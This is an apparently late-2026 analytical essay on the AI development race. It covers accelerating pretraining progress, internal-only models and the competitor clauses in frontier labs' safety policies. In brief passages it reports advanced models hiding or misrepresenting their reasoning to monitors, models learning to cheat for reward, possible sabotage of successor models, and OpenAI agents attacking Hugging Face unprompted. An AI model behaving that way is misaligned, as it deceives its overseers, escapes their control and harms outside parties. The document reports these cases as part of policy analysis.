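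Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among at each step fell by about 2 per cent a year before February 2026 and 14 per cent a year afterwards.

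This doesn't mean that AI in general is improving seven times as fast, because the loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that 19 open-weight reasoning models would have improved by 6.9 points a year even if the loss had stayed the same. That is about half as fast as the best open-weight models actually improved.

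Broader measures show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes kept to their earlier trends, and that METR's researchers suggest this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers. Epoch AI's record score rose by 12.5 points in the ten months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, close to the earlier rate of 14.

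Part of the break could also be a measurement error. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test, and after GPT-4 it changed how its models divide text into pieces. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. Recent models may also do better because they have trained on more code, but Ivanov's estimates hardly changed when he measured the loss on web pages instead, which is evidence against this.

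### Better research tools or a rival's release

If the break is real, three explanations remain: researchers now have AI to help them, OpenAI fixed internal problems, or a competitor's release made OpenAI hurry.

Most of the evidence for the first comes from Anthropic, not OpenAI. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic with unusual access to its data and staff. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI helping with research. If so, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

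METR had no decisive evidence for the 80 per cent, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about it. METR found that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but that other causes probably contributed in late 2025. Reinforcement learning could be one of them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks it let the same research effort produce more progress. The LessWrong commenter goes further and asks why Anthropic's acceleration isn't simply the one OpenAI had in 2024, a year late. In spring 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, still thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Models improved a lot over the following months, so his view and METR's may each have been right at the time.

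The sudden drop in the loss at OpenAI could have come from ordinary human research that had piled up for two years, an explanation that fits the dates well. The company's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then, OpenAI also had more computing power than its earlier training runs had used.

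A release explains the break less well. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months too late to have caused it. Google's Gemini 3, released on 18 November 2025, is a better candidate. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December and GPT-5.3 Codex, where the loss starts to improve, on 5 February. But the eleven weeks between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.3 Codex are very little time to plan, train and test a new model. Gemini 3 may have brought launches forward and given the repair work more priority, but OpenAI must have started much of that work before Gemini 3 came out.

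AI-assisted research therefore explains Anthropic's recent acceleration better than any release does, while at OpenAI the repaired pretraining is at least as good an explanation. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is weak evidence that releases speed up the competition.

Releases might now speed up the competition in a new way. If AI now does a large part of AI research, a developer that sells a strong coding model is also selling research help to its competitors. None of the earlier cases worked like this. Google could learn from ChatGPT's release what people wanted, but it could not use ChatGPT to write much of its next model.

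### Models that stay inside the company

A company that builds a model strong enough to speed up research gains a lot by using it privately, which has made unreleased models a subject of dispute. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they sell, and that many employees no longer think the companies can release them safely. These employees worry partly because reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns a higher reward. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misled them about it.

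Under one proposal, AI companies would keep their strongest models for internal use and sell outsiders only products that use them, in fields such as science and mathematics. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Keeping a model from the public does not necessarily slow the race, because its developer can still use it to build the next one, and can do so sooner without having to prepare it for customers. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists the work a public release involves, including filters against misuse, agreements with cloud companies, legal checks and training for everyday tasks such as making slides. He expects leading developers to do less and less of this work as research speeds up, because they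 will hope to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models.

The gap between private and public models can grow even if the delay before release stays the same. If a company's models improve by 14 points a year, a model it keeps private for three months is 3.5 points ahead of what the public can use. If they improve twice as fast, it is seven points ahead. OpenAI's published data include an internal model with a lower loss than anything the company has released.

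Amodei suggests that a developer should have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be available to the public for at least 90 days of that time. He argues that if a company thinks a model is too dangerous for the public, it should not trust that model to train its successor.

The comparison doesn't cover every danger. A model may be unsafe for the public because it follows instructions from people who want to make a weapon. That problem is much smaller inside a company, where the developer knows who is giving them. Patel replies that if a company's monitors can't detect a model helping a stranger build a weapon, they can't be relied on to detect it sabotaging its successor. This is a good reason to doubt the monitors, but it doesn't show that the public should have the model.

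His rule has two parts, a wait and a public release, and the wait causes nearly all of the slowdown. Suppose a company needs four months to build each new model with the help of the last one, so it produces three a year. If it has to wait another three months each time, it produces fewer than two. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the company could use older models during the wait. Amodei's version has the same wait without the public release, so it would slow the company nearly as much.

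The public release would mainly change what outsiders know and can do. Governments, researchers and customers would see how capable the models were and could find faults the company had missed. Competitors would also learn what was possible, train their own models on the answers and perhaps use the released models for research. Patel would let companies block the research use, but his rule could still help rivals catch up while it slowed the leader. Whether that would calm the race is uncertain, since a leader with a rival close behind may feel more pressure to hurry.

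Secrecy would not hide everything from those rivals. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so competitors know roughly what the model can do without having used it. OpenAI's staff apparently also knew about Anthropic's chatbot in 2022. Still, the companies think some secrets matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures justified doing so.

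A developer can speed up its rivals by publishing a method or just by letting them know what it has achieved. It can also speed up its own research by using its models internally, without telling anyone. The evidence that internal use is already speeding up the competition is moderate at best, because it rests heavily on METR's estimate for one company. If the leading developers stop releasing their strongest models, a developer could still be right that a rival will soon build something similar, but wrong that the rival will release it.

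## Safety rules that depend on what competitors do

Leading AI developers publish safety policies that list dangerous abilities and describe the safeguards a model with those abilities needs before release. Several of these policies contain a competitor clause, which makes the safeguards depend on what other developers do. Such a clause turns the inevitability argument into a standing rule, because the company decides in advance when a rival's conduct will justify weaker safeguards.

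### Marginal risk as a test for release

Competitor clauses rest on the sensible idea that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from closed models and older tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed this standard in reply to critics of open-weight models. In 2023, those critics often showed that a model could give dangerous advice, such as how to obtain a pathogen, but this proves little if a search engine gives the same advice. Under the proposal, an assessor would pick a specific threat, work out how serious it already was and how well existing defences coped, and then ask what the model added. Kapoor and colleagues found that hardly any earlier studies of misuse had made this comparison properly. There was too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk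 was, or to conclude that open models were safe.

The result of the test depends on what other tools are available at the time. If a model finds a hundred flaws in hospital software, its marginal risk is high when the best free tool finds twenty and low when that tool finds ninety-five.

A developer that releases open weights cannot withdraw the model afterwards, as the November 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI notes, so the developer has to get the comparison right before release. It should also compare its weights with other downloadable weights, not with a closed model whose developer can still cut off access.

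### How small increases add up

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 raised an objection to relying on marginal risk alone, which is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each release is 5 per cent riskier than the one before:

risk after n releases = starting risk × 1.05ⁿ

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|
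| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 20th | 5% | 165% |

If ten developers make one release each, each can truthfully say that it added only 5 per cent. Together the releases add 63 per cent, and nobody ever decides that this total is acceptable. Each release also raises the baseline for the next, so a developer that relies on the test makes the test easier for its rivals to pass.

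A fixed baseline prevents this. Suppose a rule forbids any release that would bring total risk more than 10 per cent above its level in a chosen year. The first release passes, and the second fails at 10.25 per cent. But a fixed baseline goes out of date. Once anyone can download a model that writes exploits, a developer that withholds the same ability because nobody had it five years ago will inconvenience its customers and protect few people. Developers therefore need both comparisons, one to show what a release changes and the other to show how far total risk has risen.

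OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed baselines to define some dangerous abilities. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) measures how much a model helps with new biological weapons compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model therefore counts as dangerous under these definitions even if every rival has one like it. But when the companies decide what to do about a dangerous model, they also consider what rivals are doing, which changes over time.

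### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Before OpenAI releases a model at the "High" level, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At the higher "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development.

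In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause for the case in which another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it meets four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to prove it.

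The need for confirmation makes this rule much stricter than the usual inevitability argument. A forecast that somebody will soon release something similar is not enough, and if OpenAI is unsure, its safeguards stay as they are. But the wording also covers a model that a rival has developed but not released. Attackers can't use such a model unless they steal it, so its existence is a poor reason for OpenAI to relax its own safeguards.

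The last condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to be more protective than the rival's, so the minimum it sets drops whenever the rival's safeguards weaken. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 60. OpenAI could weaken its own until they stop only 61 and still meet the condition. If the rival's then dropped to 40, OpenAI could go down to 41. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but the rival's release has already raised that risk, and OpenAI itself judges what counts as a meaningful increase. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision.

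Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it has not invoked the clause. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The clause's four conditions do not apply to that judgement, so OpenAI could lower its standard in response to a rival's carelessness without announcing the change publicly.

The clause still seemed to be in force in early September 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, used the framework to classify Astra as OpenAI's first model with Critical hacking ability and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI could hardly have used the clause to avoid those safeguards, because Anthropic had restricted access to its own most capable hacking model. But OpenAI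 may still change the clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the whole framework.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European Union

Google DeepMind took a looser approach in the February 2025 version of its safety framework. It argued that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It therefore recommended them to the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on what others did. This reasoning makes the most sense for protection against theft. If one company guards its weights against foreign spies and three others leave equally capable weights exposed, the spies will steal from the other three. The case is weaker for a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, because many people who misuse a model will use whichever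 one they already have.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, needed no separate clause because its definition of danger already included the comparison. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk enough. Read literally, this commitment would no longer cover a model once a rival had a similar one. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inform its own test for which risks to track. One criterion in that test is whether AI makes a harm newly possible. But OpenAI gives tools from 2021 as an example of the baseline, which makes the test less likely to weaken as AI improves.

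The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lets developers compare models, but it offers more protection against developers lowering their standards in response to each other. A developer can do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference model's own risks must be acceptable, so a careless rival's model does not qualify. The Code is voluntary, but it helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Because the Act also binds their competitors, it removes much of the reason for a competitor clause.

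### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release more capable models without adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. That version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exceptions in the October 2024 version. It said it might lower its own requirements if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

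In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the general promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It calls this a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to improve safety and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

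This is a version of the safer-hands argument, since it implies that pausing could make things worse. It is a reasonable objection to one company stopping indefinitely, but a much weaker one to a delay of a month or two, which would not end anybody's safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up its promise on the basis of a forecast, whereas OpenAI's clause requires a rival to have acted first.

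Competition was only part of the explanation. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its danger thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some safeguards might be impossible for a company to build alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible", and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

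Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. That is a fair reason to reject easy definitions, but it doesn't support going ahead without the safeguards. A model that lacks a safeguard is just as dangerous when nobody can build the safeguard as when somebody has neglected to. To justify going ahead, Anthropic still needs the claim about its competitors.

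### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy on 2 December. An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations that depend on competitors. The last row of the table describes another situation, for which the company makes no such promise.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay if necessary for as long as it has a significant lead |
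| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that theirs are safe | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is level or close behind | No promise to delay |

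A developer is most likely to use the inevitability argument in the last of these situations. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but this is a statement of intent that it can set aside. A single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise in the second row.

The promise in the first row also lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic is two months ahead, it can delay for about two months and then proceed, even if it still cannot make a strong argument that the model is safe.

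A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Hacking skill alone doesn't count, so Claude Mythos Preview's ability to break into software would not have triggered the promises to delay. The speed condition may be close to being met, since METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026. But the policy requires progress in overall capabilities to double in speed, which is harder to establish. Anthropic revised this part of the definition in April and again in July, saying it was difficult to put into practice.

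The two companies' rules also differ in what happens without strong evidence about rivals. OpenAI needs such evidence before it can loosen its safeguards, so its normal rules continue to apply without it. Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only if it has strong evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often not have enough information to tell which situation applies.

Anthropic's policy is stricter about disclosure and approval. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it thinks the risk from the industry as a whole is high, and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain:

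- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how much that comparison affected its decision;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report. The Trust is an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic has also said it will acknowledge when a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms, even if the model accounts for only a small share of the total risk. These rules make the inevitability argument harder to use casually, but they don't rule it out.

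Some critics therefore think the policy does little to restrain Anthropic, because reports and reviews provide information about risk but do not stop the company from training the next model. The policy also relies more than before on Anthropic's efforts to persuade governments, which critics have also faulted. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that passing the company's leaked draft of an AI bill would be clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. A month later, Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

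A competitor clause can also make safeguards stricter when a rival develops a dangerous model. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposed that when a developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, that developer would pause some of its work and other developers would be notified. They would pause related work too, and nobody would resume until they had met certain safety thresholds.

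### Whether competitors copied Anthropic's policy

If other companies copy a developer's restraint, counting only the effect on the developer's own models understates what the restraint achieves. Anthropic says its first policy had this effect, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also added filters, similar to Anthropic's, meant to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the EU later began requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks.

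The dates are more consistent with Anthropic having influenced OpenAI than Google DeepMind. OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework came out days before a second summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish one. Anthropic may have led other companies to publish sooner or influenced what they wrote, but they would probably have published such policies anyway.

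In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled those in Anthropic's updated policy. This is better evidence than Anthropic claiming the credit, because it comes from a competitor. But the similarity was in how the companies document decisions, which is far less of a burden than delaying a product.

Companies can copy the exceptions in each other's safety policies as well as the policies themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival. Google DeepMind made its safeguards conditional on what competitors do four months later, and OpenAI added its own competitor clause two months after that. The timing doesn't prove that either company followed Anthropic. But if similar timing is a reason to credit Anthropic with the spread of safety policies, it is also a reason to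 hold the company partly responsible for the spread of competitor clauses.

Amodei's evidence that competitors copy the practices that attract recruits to Anthropic has a similar weakness. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates for jobs at Anthropic need to seem a good fit, so they may cite a practice whether or not it mattered to them. He also argues that Anthropic's example makes competitors race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

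### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei's reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

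He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in a similar way.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
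3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI responded the same day. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman had promised to match the commitment on evaluators. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it was worthwhile. Amodei wrote that by the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry.

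Amodei's second essay proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and control the pace of the most advanced development. Anthropic also took some steps alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve its work on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. It also reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

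Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that 14 days is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. For the company in the earlier example, which builds three models a year, a 14-day wait reduces output to about 2.7 models a year and a 90-day wait to about 1.7. The difference suggests how much less Anthropic is willing to slow down alone than if its competitors had to slow down too.

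In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by the leading companies and for government measures to monitor them and change their incentives. OpenAI said it would soon publish detailed proposals for pacing. The call for collective action is a weaker commitment than OpenAI's promise about evaluators, because it depends on other companies joining.

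An obvious objection is that companies should not set their own limits on how quickly they release AI. Anthropic decides which of its models count as advancing the frontier, how long it waits and when the pause on releases ends. It can change those decisions as easily as it changed its policy in February, and since it went public in November it has had public shareholders to satisfy. Amodei partly concedes the point by proposing legislation.

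Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to replace their separate promises with a joint one. Amodei wanted the US government to issue a waiver so that companies could coordinate, but Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes how four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI within days, using the companies' public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, but allows each to make the same decision independently. A company therefore takes fairly little legal risk if it decides alone to delay its model, and more if it publicly offers to delay on the condition that its rivals do too, although such an offer might do more to slow the race.

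### Whether one company's restraint is pointless

These events show that competitors don't always ignore a company that restrains itself. Altman matched Anthropic's promise about evaluators within hours. But giving outsiders access is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a model, so his response is weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay. Anthropic revealed its six-week delay only on 30 November, so it is too early to know whether anyone will follow.

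OpenAI also had its own reasons to slow down. It slowed Astra's development five weeks before Amodei's first essay, as Constantin (2026) reported at the time in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. Constantin reports that one of these safeguards, monitoring, added about 20 per cent to the company's computing overhead. OpenAI accepted this overhead without a promise that its competitors would do the same. This is a better example of costly restraint than the promise about evaluators, and Anthropic's essay cannot have caused it.

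A delay can also do some good even if nobody copies it. In general, one company acting alone can postpone a new capability by the length of its delay or its lead, whichever is shorter. If a leading company waits six weeks, the world gets the capability six weeks later if the nearest rival is two months behind, but only three weeks later if the rival is three weeks behind. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

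That calculation assumes that rivals progress at the same speed whatever the leader does. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown by American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If so, some of the competitors that seem to make restraint pointless are close behind only because the leaders keep advancing.

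Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for the delay. Parekh reports that its shares, which had recently fallen below their IPO price, rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is poor evidence of how investors would react to a longer delay, but it is slight evidence against the idea that the market makes any restraint impossible.

### What a defensible clause needs

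Some kind of competitor clause is reasonable. If a rival has published a model that gives everyone a dangerous ability, a developer may achieve very little by blocking the same ability, and may make its own model less useful to defenders. The clause should apply only after a rival has made such a release. The release also has to match the one the developer is considering, so a rival's restricted model would not justify releasing open weights. Ideally somebody outside the company would confirm both conditions, because a developer under pressure to launch will be tempted to overestimate how capable or careless its rivals are.

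The developer should announce the change before it takes effect, so that researchers can challenge the comparison and competitors can correct false claims about their safeguards. If it waits until after it has openly released a model's weights, it can't undo a mistake.

Developers should also keep a minimum level of safeguards whatever their rivals do. OpenAI promises only to keep its safeguards above its rival's. Anthropic does better for chemical and biological weapons, saying it will maintain or improve its existing protections regardless of what other companies do. A developer could set a similar minimum for hacking, for example by always blocking requests for complete attacks on hospitals.

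Finally, the developer should compare the total risk with its level on a fixed date and limit how far it may rise. Under the 10 per cent limit in the earlier example, a developer could use the clause for the first release but not for the second, even though each adds only 5 per cent. The second release would need a different justification, such as benefits that outweigh all the accumulated risk.

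A clause that lets a developer weaken its safeguards in response to a rival also needs to say when the stronger safeguards return. OpenAI's clause sets no date or event for this. If the rival repairs its safeguards or withdraws its model, the developer should restore its own safeguards, because the reason for the exception no longer applies. Otherwise the rival can cite the developer's weakened safeguards as a reason to lower its own again.
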